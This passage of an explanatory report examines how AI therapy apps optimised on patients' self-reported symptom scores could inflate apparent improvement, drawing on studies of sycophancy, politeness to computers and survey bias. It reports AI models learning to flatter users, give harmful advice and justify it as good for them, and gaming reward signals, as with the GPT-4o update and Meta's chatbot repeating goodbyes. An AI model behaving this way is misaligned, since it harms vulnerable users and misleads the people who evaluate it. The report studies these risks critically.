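The model's own explanations were no more reliable. Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning privately before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had never involved written reasoning. Sometimes it misread the user's situation to make the justification fit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of why it gave the advice. They do suggest that an app trained on Nora's answers could justify whatever raised its score as good for her.

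### How a symptom score differs from a thumbs-up

These results show how training on exploitable feedback affects models, but not how common such feedback is among real people, because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful behaviour. They considered the feedback in the smoking setting unrealistic, for example. Their models were also small, though the same behaviour appeared in a second family of models with up to 27 billion weights.

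The largest difference from Nora's case is that the simulated therapy users rated replies. They had no depression that could improve or get worse, so the experiment provides no data for calculating report inflation.

A questionnaire about the past two weeks, such as the PHQ-9, might be a safer reward in one respect, because it penalises some of the harmful advice that users like at first. A person may enjoy being told to go ahead and drink, and immediately give a thumbs-up. Two weeks later, the drinking may have made their sleep, energy and mood worse, and those symptoms would count against the app on the questionnaire.

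A questionnaire score also gives a training algorithm less information. Nora has about four sessions for each questionnaire, so one score covers many replies, and events in her life affect it too. An app would need more patients to learn which replies lower the score. This slows learning to inflate reports and learning to treat depression equally.

However, the longer interval can also reward influence that takes weeks to build up. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two steps. They attributed this to the limits of their method and expected manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve.

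### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, partly because it had been trained on real users' ratings. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the update was released on 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

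OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The episode therefore supports a link between user ratings and sycophancy but cannot show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

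How the update passed review matters just as much to a therapy operator. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, which the company judges by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the trial users liked the model. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

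That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly trained the model to win. An operator that trains a model on PHQ-9 scores and then uses those scores to choose which version to release would have the same problem, however many patients took part.

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with replies that people enjoy at first and regret later. But people can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that does them no good, and OpenAI did not report measuring how its users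 were doing.

### What Meta's users rewarded with hearts

Meta tested different amounts of training on user feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. Meta trained a model on a million past conversations to predict which replies would receive a heart. It then used the model's predictions as a reward in training a larger chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on expert annotators' judgements.

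They compared three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The chatbot gained them mainly by becoming more cheerful. It also learned to say goodbye more often, because users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. When one user typed gibberish, the version trained with the most weight on hearts said goodbye again and again.

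Han and colleagues call this reward hacking. It is a clear example from a real product, since saying goodbye did not make the earlier conversation any better. The version with the smaller weight did not repeat itself this way, but still said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline.

Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a change that would matter more in therapy. In one example, a user mentioned that their day was going badly. The lower-scoring reply ended with a question about what was on their mind. The higher-scoring reply replaced that question with a reminder that tough times are temporary and an offer of resources. A therapist who stops asking patients what is wrong will learn less about how to help them, even if patients like the reassurance.

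The number of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. These uses are the closest to Nora's conversations with her app, and perhaps the ones where a warm tone most affects people's ratings.

Some of the increase may not be inflation, because people may value a cheerful reply for its own sake. The helpfulness score is also only a model's prediction of what annotators would prefer. Han and colleagues had some reason to train on hearts. New users whose share of replies given hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But that relationship held before they trained a chatbot to collect hearts, and people may return to a chatbot because they depend on it. The experiment shows that ratings and helpfulness can move in opposite directions, but it did not measure whether users were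 better or worse off.

Meta's safeguards only partly worked. The model that predicted hearts gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom like being refused. Filtering its training data with a safety classifier helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to correct this. They ruled out longer replies as the reason for the extra hearts, since average length changed by no more than 2%. Their main practical solution was to give hearts less weight. They also proposed rewarding hearts only when a reply scores highly for helpfulness, which should stop a needless goodbye from being rewarded, but left this for future work.

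### A pain programme rewarded for steps

Some health programmes learned from patients' reports before ChatGPT existed. Between 2017 and 2020, John Piette of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested AI-CBT, a ten-week programme of cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic back pain, with 278 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Human therapists provided the treatment, and each week the software recommended a 45-minute telephone session, a 15-minute one or a recorded message from the therapist. The comparison group was offered ten 45-minute sessions.

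*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016), the trial's protocol, specified a contextual bandit. This algorithm repeatedly chooses among a few options, records the reward and shifts towards the options that work best for similar people, while still occasionally trying the others. The planned reward was the number of steps a patient took. Patients would wear a pedometer and report the count every day by pressing keys during an automated call. They would also report how much they had practised their coping skills and how far pain had limited them. The software would take these answers into account, but they would not count towards the reward.

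Piette and colleagues chose steps as an objective measure of physical functioning and a direct target of the therapy. They knew that people make random errors when estimating their own activity and tend to give answers that make them look good. According to Healio (2022), the daily calls in the trial also covered mood, pain intensity and sleep. The results abstract describes the software's input only as patients' feedback from these calls, so the reward used in the trial may have differed from the one planned.

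A pedometer reading that a patient keys in is still partly a self-report. Patients could round the number up or enter their goal, which was 10% above their average for the previous week. If they exaggerated more after speaking to a therapist who praised their progress, the algorithm would have learned to recommend more calls from therapists. But it could choose only the length and form of the next session, not write a flattering reply or prepare a patient for the next question, so it had far fewer ways to influence reports than a chatbot has. Comparing the reported steps with counts taken directly from the pedometers would reveal any inflation.

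The outcome was measured separately, using the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, which scores how much back pain limits daily life on a scale from 0 to 24. Under the protocol, trained research assistants telephoned patients after three and six months and asked them to complete it. The software did not collect these answers, and its reward did not depend on them. The answers were still self-reports, and patients could tell which programme they had received.

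The trial tested whether AI-CBT was at least nearly as good as standard care. Neuroscience News reprints the results, which appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022. After three months, the AI-CBT group scored 0.72 points lower on disability than the standard-care group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.06 lower to 0.62 higher. After six months, it scored 1.24 points lower, with an interval from 2.48 lower to 0. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse. At six months, 37% of the AI-CBT group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard-care group, and AI-CBT used less than half as much therapist time.

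The software is unlikely to have produced these results by causing patients to inflate their reports, because the inflation would have had to carry over from daily step counts to a different questionnaire months later. Other differences between the groups could have contributed. For example, 82% of AI-CBT patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% of those offered standard sessions. The trial shows that a system can learn from patients' daily reports while other people collect the answers used to judge whether it works.

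### Coaching messages judged by their readers

A more recent field study, *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026), used one rating as both the reward and the main result. Each day for four weeks, 54 participants, mostly young people at a university, answered questions about their mood and confidence, wrote a short reflection, received one message encouraging physical activity and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

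Each day, the app randomly picked one of five ways to produce the message. Two used fixed templates for four techniques, such as pointing out the benefits of exercise or comparing people with others. One of these picked the technique at random, and the other used a bandit algorithm. In two more, a language model chose the technique and wrote the message, and in one of these its input also included the participant's earlier messages and ratings. In the fifth, a bandit algorithm chose the technique and the language model wrote the message. The bandit algorithms learned only from the helpfulness ratings.

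Templates averaged ratings of 2.62 when the technique was chosen at random and 2.76 when the bandit chose it. The three methods that used a language model averaged between 3.79 and 3.89, with no clear difference between them. Learning from ratings therefore added no detectable benefit. But each bandit had fewer than 200 ratings to learn from over the whole study, so this is weak evidence about what a system would learn from thousands of patients.

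In interviews, participants said they wanted a message that responded to what they had written, which may help explain the language model's advantage. One complained of a generic reply, "I gave this whole message for like nothing." The language model's messages were also longer than the templates, and Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) caution in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, an earlier analysis of the same data, that length alone may make a message seem more personal. Participants in a better mood also gave higher ratings, by about 0.3 points for a 50-point difference on a 100-point mood scale, after adjustment for other factors.

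A message that feels more helpful may not get anyone to exercise. Only 28 participants completed a motivation questionnaire both before and after the study. They reported less guilt about not exercising, but agreed more strongly that exercise was a waste of time. Neither change was statistically reliable once Song and colleagues corrected for the number of questions, and the final survey fell during exams. Every participant had also received a mixture of all five kinds of message, so the questionnaire could not show which kind had worked. Song and colleagues recommend that future studies measure daily steps or other activity. Their study had no such measure, so it could not detect report inflation, although the conditions for it were present.

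People's judgements of the same messages can change easily when they learn how the messages were produced. Hofer and colleagues asked a very small group of nine participants to rank ten messages they had received, explained how the app had produced each one, and asked them to rank the same messages again. On a scale where 1 is best, the average rank of messages from the language model without access to earlier ratings worsened from 3.49 to 4.12, while templates chosen by the bandit improved from 7.23 to 6.64. One participant trusted "the learning system" more than "just normal AI" because it seemed to have trained on more relevant data.

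## How the person's answer is influenced by who asks

The nine participants in the coaching study ranked the same messages differently after they learned how the app had produced them. What patients know could also change their answers to a symptom questionnaire. By week eight, Nora knows that the app asking about her mood has also been treating it, and she has seen the line on its graph fall. Psychologists have studied such influences since the 1960s, first in laboratory experiments and later with computers.

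### Cues about the hoped-for answer

Demand characteristics are cues that reveal which answer someone hopes for. The psychiatrist Martin Orne introduced the term to explain how people behave in experiments in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour asked why, while similar people he asked to do them for an experiment asked where. He also gave people a huge pile of sheets covered in additions and waited for them to give up, but they kept going for hours, even when instructed to tear up each sheet they finished.

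Orne concluded that people in experiments try to be good participants. They assume the task has a purpose, look for clues to it and often behave in the way that would make the study succeed. The clues can come from the instructions, the equipment or the order of events. Nora's app provides several, including its graph, where a falling line means progress.

Demand characteristics may also help explain why scores fell in the trial by Young and colleagues after interviewers stressed the word "bothered". Some people probably understood the question better, but others may have inferred that their first answers were too high.

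Knowing the hoped-for answer does not always change behaviour. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not alter the treatment effects. It also cites a review of 19 studies that found no single effect of being observed. But unlike most people in a one-off study, who have little reason to care how it turns out, someone who has spent eight weeks with a therapist may care a great deal.

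### Four causes of a kinder answer

A patient can underreport her symptoms for several reasons, and each is weakened by a different change in how she receives the questions.

| Cause | What Nora might think | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the hoped-for result | "I ought to be better by now" | Removing hints about the expected result |
| Politeness to the asker | "It would be rude to say this hasn't worked" | Having someone else ask |
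| Gratitude or attachment | "It has been kind to me and I want it to do well" | Assuring her that her answers won't affect the app |
| Wanting to look well | "I don't want anyone to think I'm not coping" | Letting her answer in private |

Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate politeness with a telephone call. If one of them rang to ask how you liked their book, you would probably say it was fine, but you might be less positive if a stranger asked. You would have no need to be polite about the book to a stranger, but if it had helped you through a bad year, gratitude could still make your answer more positive.

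Researchers call the last cause in the table social desirability bias. It comes from respondents' concern about how they appear, so it can affect answers given to a stranger. Replacing Nora's app with a human interviewer could make it worse, because she might be more embarrassed in front of a person. An operator that wants accurate answers therefore needs to know which cause is strongest among its patients.

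### Rating a computer on the same computer

*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports the experiment closest to Nora's situation. It tested whether people judge a computer more kindly when that computer asks for the judgement. In each of two studies, 30 people each worked with a computer and then rated it either on the same computer, on an identical one elsewhere or on paper.

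Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the first study. The participants, ten in each group, were Stanford undergraduates who used computers every day. The computer presented 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave a 12-question test. It told every participant that they had answered the same eight questions correctly. As it went through the results, it praised its own teaching, for example by displaying that it had "performed extremely well".

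Participants then rated the tutoring and scoring sessions on 21 items, using adjectives such as "competent", "helpful" and "warm". The average was 5.6 for those who answered on the same computer and 4.5 for those who answered on the identical one. Those who answered on paper also gave less positive ratings than the same-computer group. Each group had only ten people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The reported test statistic implies that the true gap between the two computer groups could be from about 0.4 to 1.8 points.

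Ratings also varied less from person to person in the same-computer group, where the average standard deviation of an item was 2.0, compared with 2.5 in the different-computer group. Nass and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that polite opinions are more alike than honest ones. In the second study, which used computers that spoke, people again gave the most positive and most uniform ratings when they answered on the computer they were rating.

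The comparison between computers separates politeness from guessing the hoped-for result quite well. Everyone had received the same self-praise, and so the same clue about which answer would be welcome. The main difference was which computer asked. The separation isn't perfect, because people who changed computers also had a short break and changed rooms before they answered.

The students rated the computer itself, but the PHQ-9 does not mention the app, so politeness can lower Nora's score only if she feels that reporting bad sleep would be a criticism of the app that treats her. A graph that presents her symptoms as the app's results encourages that feeling. Even so, the effect on symptom reports is probably smaller than the effect on the students' ratings. The gap between the two computers was about one and a half standard deviations, which would be nearly 8 points on the PHQ-9 if scores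 had a standard deviation of 5. It is hard to believe that politeness alone could lower a patient's score from 16 to 8.

### An animated interviewer called Max

Modern therapy apps hold conversations, and some have a face or a voice. Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009) ran a similar experiment in *Media Equation Revisited*. In it, 63 participants talked with Max, an animated character, for ten minutes and then rated it in one of three ways. Max asked some of them directly, others filled in a paper questionnaire while facing Max, and the rest filled in the questionnaire in another room.

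People rated Max higher when Max asked for the ratings than when they filled in a paper form in the same room. Max was present both times, so the difference must have come from Max asking or from the use of paper. A patient may therefore be franker on a paper form, even with her therapy app in front of her, than when she answers the app itself.

Hoffmann and colleagues also tested an objection to the earlier work, that people may have been polite to the programmer they imagined behind the machine, and ruled it out as an explanation for their own result. For report inflation, it hardly matters whom Nora has in mind, because her score is just as wrong if she inflates her answers to be nice to the company's engineers.

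### Failures to find the effect

Other tests have found no politeness, or even the reverse. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, had 25 people carry out seven tasks on handheld computers or a smartphone. Participants listed fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present. How well they had managed the tasks seemed to explain their opinions much better than the device's presence did, possibly because people who have just struggled with a device don't feel like being polite to it.

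Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, changed only what people believed about the interviewer. Forty students did a mock job interview with the same distorted voice recording, which half believed was a person and half believed was a computer program. Students who believed they were talking to a person smiled more and filled more of the silences. The two groups did not clearly differ in how they rated the interviewer, but the study was too small to rule out a difference.

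That experiment is also relevant to gratitude. The interviewer told a randomly chosen half of the students that they had got the job and the other half that they had not. Those who were told they had got it found the interviewer more likeable and more expert, whether they thought it was a person or a computer. An app that regularly congratulates Nora on her progress could earn the same goodwill.

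The strongest evidence against the claim that people are polite to computers is Heyselaar's study, which repeated the first experiment by Nass and colleagues with 132 participants in the Netherlands. Heyselaar used the same script, facts, test and self-praise, but left out the group that answered on paper. This time, the average rating was 5.7 whether participants answered on the same computer or a different one, and answers varied equally in both groups.

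This result makes the original effect of about one and a half standard deviations very unlikely for today's desktop computers. But with 74 people in one group and 58 in the other, it cannot rule out a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 were 5, that would be 1.5 points, almost a third of Nora's improvement.

Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite in both rooms because people now assume that all computers share their data through the cloud. Both averages are close to the original same-computer average of 5.6, which fits this explanation, but Dutch students in 2022 may simply give higher ratings than Stanford students did in the early 1990s. If this explanation is right, sending Nora's questionnaire to a different device would not make her more candid unless she also believed that the app would not receive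 her answers.

Heyselaar thinks it more likely that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. For example, studies of a talking navigation system in 2005 and of Amazon's Alexa found social responses, while a study of robots in 2021 did not. But participants in Goldstein and colleagues' study were not polite to handheld computers, even though the computers were new to all of them. Novelty is therefore not enough, and a device may also have to work well or behave socially.

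### What changes with language-model chatbots

A language model gives people far more reason to respond socially than a 1990s computer that displayed fixed sentences. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect found with those earlier computers should still apply to chatbots, because chatbots are new and give stronger social cues. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots can remember a user and adapt to them.

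Nobody appears to have published the direct test, in which patients report their symptoms either to the chatbot that treated them or to an identical one that did not. Such a test would have to be much larger than the early experiments. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, it would need about 390 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference.

The closest recent study, *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), had 132 adults in the United Kingdom and China complete the PHQ-9 twice, once by themselves on a form and once with HopeBot, a chatbot based on GPT-4o. HopeBot chatted with them for up to 20 turns to build rapport, asked the nine questions and clarified anything ambiguous. A person's two scores typically differed by only one point, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect,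 was 0.92.

Being asked by a friendly chatbot therefore does not change most people's scores much. But this agreement is a weak test for bias in one direction. If everyone scored one point lower with the chatbot, and scores had a standard deviation of 5, the intraclass correlation could still be 0.98. People may also have remembered their first answers and repeated them. Most importantly, HopeBot had not treated anyone, so its users had no therapy to be grateful for or results to protect.

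Guo and colleagues also asked 75 of the participants to compare the two assessments, and 71% of them had more confidence in the chatbot's score. They mentioned its clear structure, guidance and supportive tone. A supportive tone may help people think carefully about their symptoms, but it might also make them want to please whoever is asking.

People may become less polite to an AI but more attached to it over a long treatment. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites Lazebnik and colleagues (2025), who found that people become less polite during a conversation with an AI, and faster than in a conversation between two people. Attachment can grow with use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model used summaries of earlier conversations or survey answers for some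 participants and had no personal information about the others.

Repeated use changed how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. An operator could therefore not expect to prevent attachment by switching off the app's memory. Everyone in the study talked with a model, so some of the change over the five days might have come from answering the same questions every evening. In an older study that Heyselaar cites, people talked with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks, and their ratings of intimacy and likeability instead fell with each conversation. Mitsuku was much worse at conversation than today's models, and people may have become bored with it.

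Five days of advice is also much less than eight weeks of therapy for depression. If attachment keeps growing throughout the therapy, it will be strongest when the operator collects the final score.

### Why people also tell machines more

There is good evidence that people answer more honestly when a machine asks the questions. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) cites a meta-analysis which found that people disclose more personal information to computerised assessments than to traditional ones. The effect is strongest when the information concerns something illegal, unethical or stigmatised. The paper also cites work in which people were more honest about suicidal thoughts with a computer than in a traditional assessment. This matters for the PHQ-9, whose ninth item asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm.

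The researchers' own experiment used an animated interviewer that asked people about their health and wellbeing, nodding and responding as a sympathetic listener would. They told some participants that the interviewer was fully automatic, and others that it was like a puppet and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a human operator controlled the interviewer in some sessions and software controlled it in the others.

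Half of the 154 people in the analysis believed that they were talking to a computer with nobody watching, and the other half believed that a human was controlling it. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and did less to manage the impression they made. Whether a human was actually in control made no difference to either result.

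Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people for the experiment but excluded some, including those who did not believe what they had been told, so the groups they compared were no longer strictly random. Both measures also came from questionnaires that people filled in after the interview, and people who report little fear of disclosure may still give inaccurate answers.

Nora may not get this benefit in full. Her answers go into a database, her doctor may look at them, and an insurer may base payment on them. Clinicians also oversee the care in services such as Limbic's. If Nora keeps these people in mind, talking to the app could feel more like talking to the interviewer with a colleague behind it. But some users find chatbots easier to be honest with. One participant in *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of chatbots for mental health support, said they had been "more honest with the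 chatbot than I have been with my therapist at times".

Better conversation may reduce the advantage. *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance* (Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues, 2018) compared chatbots that gave stock replies with chatbots that responded to what the person said. If someone named a war film as their favourite, for example, the responsive chatbot might reply that it rarely watched war films. The study also compared chatbots with and without a face, and included a face-to-face interview and an online survey.

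The students in this study answered questions about drinking, which an earlier group had rated as sensitive, and about general health, which that group was more comfortable discussing. On the sensitive questions, they gave more socially desirable answers to chatbots with better conversational abilities. Giving the chatbot a face had a weaker effect. Schuetzler and colleagues argue that a chatbot that seems to understand an answer may also seem to judge it. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI interviewers, cites a similar study by Rhim and colleagues, in which more conversational chatbots led people to disclose more but also slightly increased social desirability bias.

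### Candour in week zero and kindness in week eight

The findings on disclosure and politeness can both be right, because people were answering different questions. In the disclosure studies, people described themselves to a machine that had done nothing for them. They had something to hide and little reason to be polite to the machine. In the politeness studies, people judged a machine that had just taught or entertained them, and a frank answer revealed nothing embarrassing about them.

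When Nora reports her symptoms to her AI therapist, her answers describe her private state and also, at least in her mind, how well the therapist has done. The balance between the two can shift during treatment. In week zero, the app is a machine she has never used, and she may be very candid. By week eight, she sees it as the therapist who helped her with her fears about her daughter, and she may be less candid.

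A constant bias does not affect the measured improvement. Suppose Nora would score 16 for depression in week zero and 13 in week eight if nothing influenced her answers. If embarrassment always led her to hide two points of symptoms, she would score 14 and then 11, and the fall would still be three points. If she instead answered candidly in week zero but understated her symptoms by two points in week eight out of kindness, she would score 16 and then 11. The fall would be five points, two of which would be report inflation.

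Trust could also make improvement look smaller than it is. Nora might hide two points in week zero because she isn't sure who will read her answers, and admit everything in week eight. She would then score 14 and 13, and two points of real improvement wouldn't show. This is most likely with symptoms people are ashamed of, such as suicidal thoughts.

The experiments don't show which pattern is more common with AI therapists, because none both followed patients through treatment and varied who asked the questions. But an operator that selects versions of its app by their scores will favour whatever leads patients to answer candidly at the start and kindly at the end. A plain, anonymous-looking questionnaire at the start and a warm conversation before the final questionnaire would have this effect, though each looks like a reasonable design choice.

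### Measuring the bias by adding to it

To find out how much expectations influence answers, Orne suggested describing a procedure to people who have not been through it and asking them to respond as if they had. An auditor could show volunteers the app's screens and graph, tell them that a patient started at 16, and ask them to fill in the PHQ-9 as that patient would in week eight. If they produced a score of about 11, the cues alone would be enough to suggest a five-point fall, but this would not prove that real patients had followed the cues.

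*Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) presents a method for measuring how much participants change their answers to suit the researchers. Some participants are told that the researchers expect a high answer, and others that the researchers expect a low one. If these messages are at least as strong as the cues already in the study, the average answer people would give without any such influence should lie between the two groups' averages.

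De Quidt and colleagues tested how much people change their answers to suit what they think researchers want, which is called a demand effect. About 19,000 participants took part, across 11 standard economics tasks such as sharing money with a stranger. The researchers told one group that they expected higher answers and another that they expected lower ones, and the groups' averages differed by about 0.13 standard deviations. When they instead told participants that answering higher or lower than they normally would was doing the researchers a favour, the difference grew to about 0.6 standard deviations. De Quidt and colleagues concluded that ordinary demand effects are probably modest, since few researchers ask for a result so openly.

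The same method can put limits on a treatment's benefit. The lowest plausible benefit is the treated group's improvement when people hear that little improvement is expected, minus the comparison group's improvement when people hear that a lot is expected. Swapping the messages gives the highest plausible benefit.

*Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being*, a review of studies with college students, includes a trial in which PHQ-9 scores fell by 5.25 points with a chatbot and by 2.98 points in the control group, an advantage of 2.27 points for the chatbot. Suppose, for example, that changes in score have a standard deviation of 5, that students respond to the messages as strongly as de Quidt and colleagues' participants did, and that the two messages shift answers by the same amount in opposite directions.

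| Message | Gap between "high" and "low" versions | Lowest plausible benefit | Highest plausible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.65 points | 1.62 points | 2.92 points |
| Strong | 3.00 points | −0.73 points | 5.27 points |

To estimate the lowest benefit under the mild message, we subtract half of 0.65 points from the chatbot group's improvement and add the same amount to the control group's. This gives about 4.92 points for the chatbot group and 3.30 for the control group, so most of the chatbot's advantage remains. Under the strong message, the range of possible benefits includes zero, so demand effects could in principle account for the whole difference.

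These worst cases assume that demand pushes the two groups' answers in opposite directions. If both groups feel the same pressure to report improvement, its effects cancel out and the advantage remains 2.27 points. Equal pressure is more plausible when the control group also receives something it expects to help than when it receives nothing.

It is unclear which row is more relevant to an AI therapist. De Quidt and colleagues' participants mostly made small decisions about money in a single online session, and had no relationship with the researchers. Few apps would openly ask for a lower score as a favour, but a patient who likes her therapist may want to give one without being asked.

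An operator could measure the effect among its own patients by varying a sentence above the week-eight questionnaire. Patients would be randomly split into three equal groups. One group would read that most people report fewer problems by this stage, another would read that most people still report many, and the third would see no such sentence. The difference between the first two groups' answers would show how much patients' expectations affect what they report. The sentence could also lead someone to hide suicidal thoughts, so a clinician would have to ask about those separately.

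Even a small gap would not rule out report inflation. One sentence on a screen may influence Nora much less than eight weeks of encouragement, so the true answer could lie outside the bounds. The sentence also changes only what she thinks others expect. If she lowers her score because she is fond of the app or doesn't want to look like a burden, she may lower it by the same amount whichever of the three groups she is in, and the comparison will not detect it.

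## How questions, timing and missing answers change the score

Even if Nora answered every question with no wish to please anyone, her scores might still exaggerate her improvement. An operator that runs the measurement chooses whom to enrol, when to take the first score, when and how to ask again, and what to do about patients who don't reply. Some operators also use software to turn conversations into scores.

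*Designing an AI Health Coach and Studying its Utility* (Mohan, Venkatakrishnan and Hartzler, 2020) describes NutriWalking, a walking coach that was an early example of one app doing most of this. For six weeks it set exercise goals for 21 adults with diabetes and depression, asked whether they had met those goals ("nope", "almost" or "did it") and used the answers to set the next ones. It had no sensors, so the evidence that people exercised more came from what they told the app.

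### Enrolling people when their scores are high

People tend to look for treatment when they feel worse than usual, and many programmes require a minimum score. The average score of the people who enrol will therefore probably fall even without treatment, which is called regression to the mean. A high score reflects both lasting depression and temporary influences, such as a bad fortnight or a careless tick, which are unlikely to be as strong the next time.

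The size of the fall depends on the questionnaire's reliability, which is the share of the variation in people's scores that persists from one occasion to the next. Suppose reliability is 0.8, the population averages 7 on the PHQ-9 and the people who enrol average 15. Their average is 8 points above the population's, and 80% of that gap, or 6.4 points, will remain. Their next average will be 7 + 6.4 = 13.4, a fall of 1.6 points.

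The size of the fall also depends on how the operator recruits. If the same average of 15 came from patients at a clinic where the typical score is 12, the gap would be 3 points and the fall only 0.6. A service that finds patients by screening the general public can therefore expect a larger fall than one that relies on doctors' referrals, even if the treatment is identical.

Some of this fall may be real, as when a bad fortnight passes, but the part that comes from careless ticks is report inflation.

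An operator could enlarge the effect by giving the questionnaire twice and recording the higher score as the baseline. If scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 5 points and a reliability of 0.8, passing influences have an SD of about 2.2 points, and using the higher score would raise the baseline by about 1.3 points on average. The operator could instead remove most of the problem by using the first score to enroll patients and the second as the baseline. The second score plays no part in choosing the patients, so chance is as likely to make it too low as too high.

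### Why first answers tend to be worse

A second questionnaire before treatment has another advantage. Researchers have noticed for over 50 years that people report fewer symptoms in later surveys than in their first. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018) tested whether the first answers were too high or the later ones too low, using four experiments in which people started answering on different dates, most of them chosen at random.

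In the first experiment, law graduates reported their mood around a bar exam. One group gave its first answers a week after the exam, when most people had recovered. This group's morning anxiety was 0.84 SDs higher than that of graduates who had already been answering for weeks. The late group had only 23 people, but the result is better explained by first answers being too high than by later answers being too low.

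The third experiment is closer to Nora's case, because students reported every two months on their mental distress over the previous six weeks. First-time answers were 0.29 SDs higher. That would be about 1.5 points on a PHQ-9 with an SD of 5, although the students filled in a different questionnaire.

Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Bias in Self-Reports*, which covers three studies with 5,285 people recruited online. In one study, some people rated their anxiety on a Tuesday and again on the Wednesday, while others started on the Wednesday. On the Wednesday, people rating their anxiety for the first time averaged 2.36 on a five-point scale, while those rating it for the second time averaged 2.02.

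Not every study finds the effect. Anvari and colleagues cite a diary study of more than 1,200 women in Germany that found no sign of it, and *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found none in repeated ratings of emotions. For pain programmes, *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* found signs of a first-interview bias in reports of pain and fatigue, but the diaries it used did not have random starting dates.

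Nobody has established the cause. In Shrout and colleagues' last experiment, 44 students spent a week answering similar questions for what they thought was an unrelated health study. When they then started the main study, their answers were no higher than those of students who had been in it all along. Practice with the questions may therefore be enough to remove the effect, and an operator that takes its only baseline at sign-up gives its patients no practice.

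Regression to the mean and high first answers could together lower the average score by about three points without any treatment. Some trials report similar falls. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points with AI therapy and 2.5 with ChatGPT. Random assignment makes both groups subject to the same effects, so they can still be compared fairly, but neither fall on its own shows that a chatbot helped.

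### Choosing the moment to ask

The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, but patients answer it at one moment. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* argues that a person's mood is most likely to influence their reports about things that are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. Most of the nine items ask about such things.

Mood can change a lot in two days. In Shrout and colleagues' second experiment, students' morning anxiety fell by one standard deviation between the day before an exam and the day after it, while their reports of physical symptoms fell by 0.18 standard deviations. Answers about the past fortnight should also change less than answers about the present moment, but an app that schedules its own questionnaires can still pick a day when the score is likely to be better.

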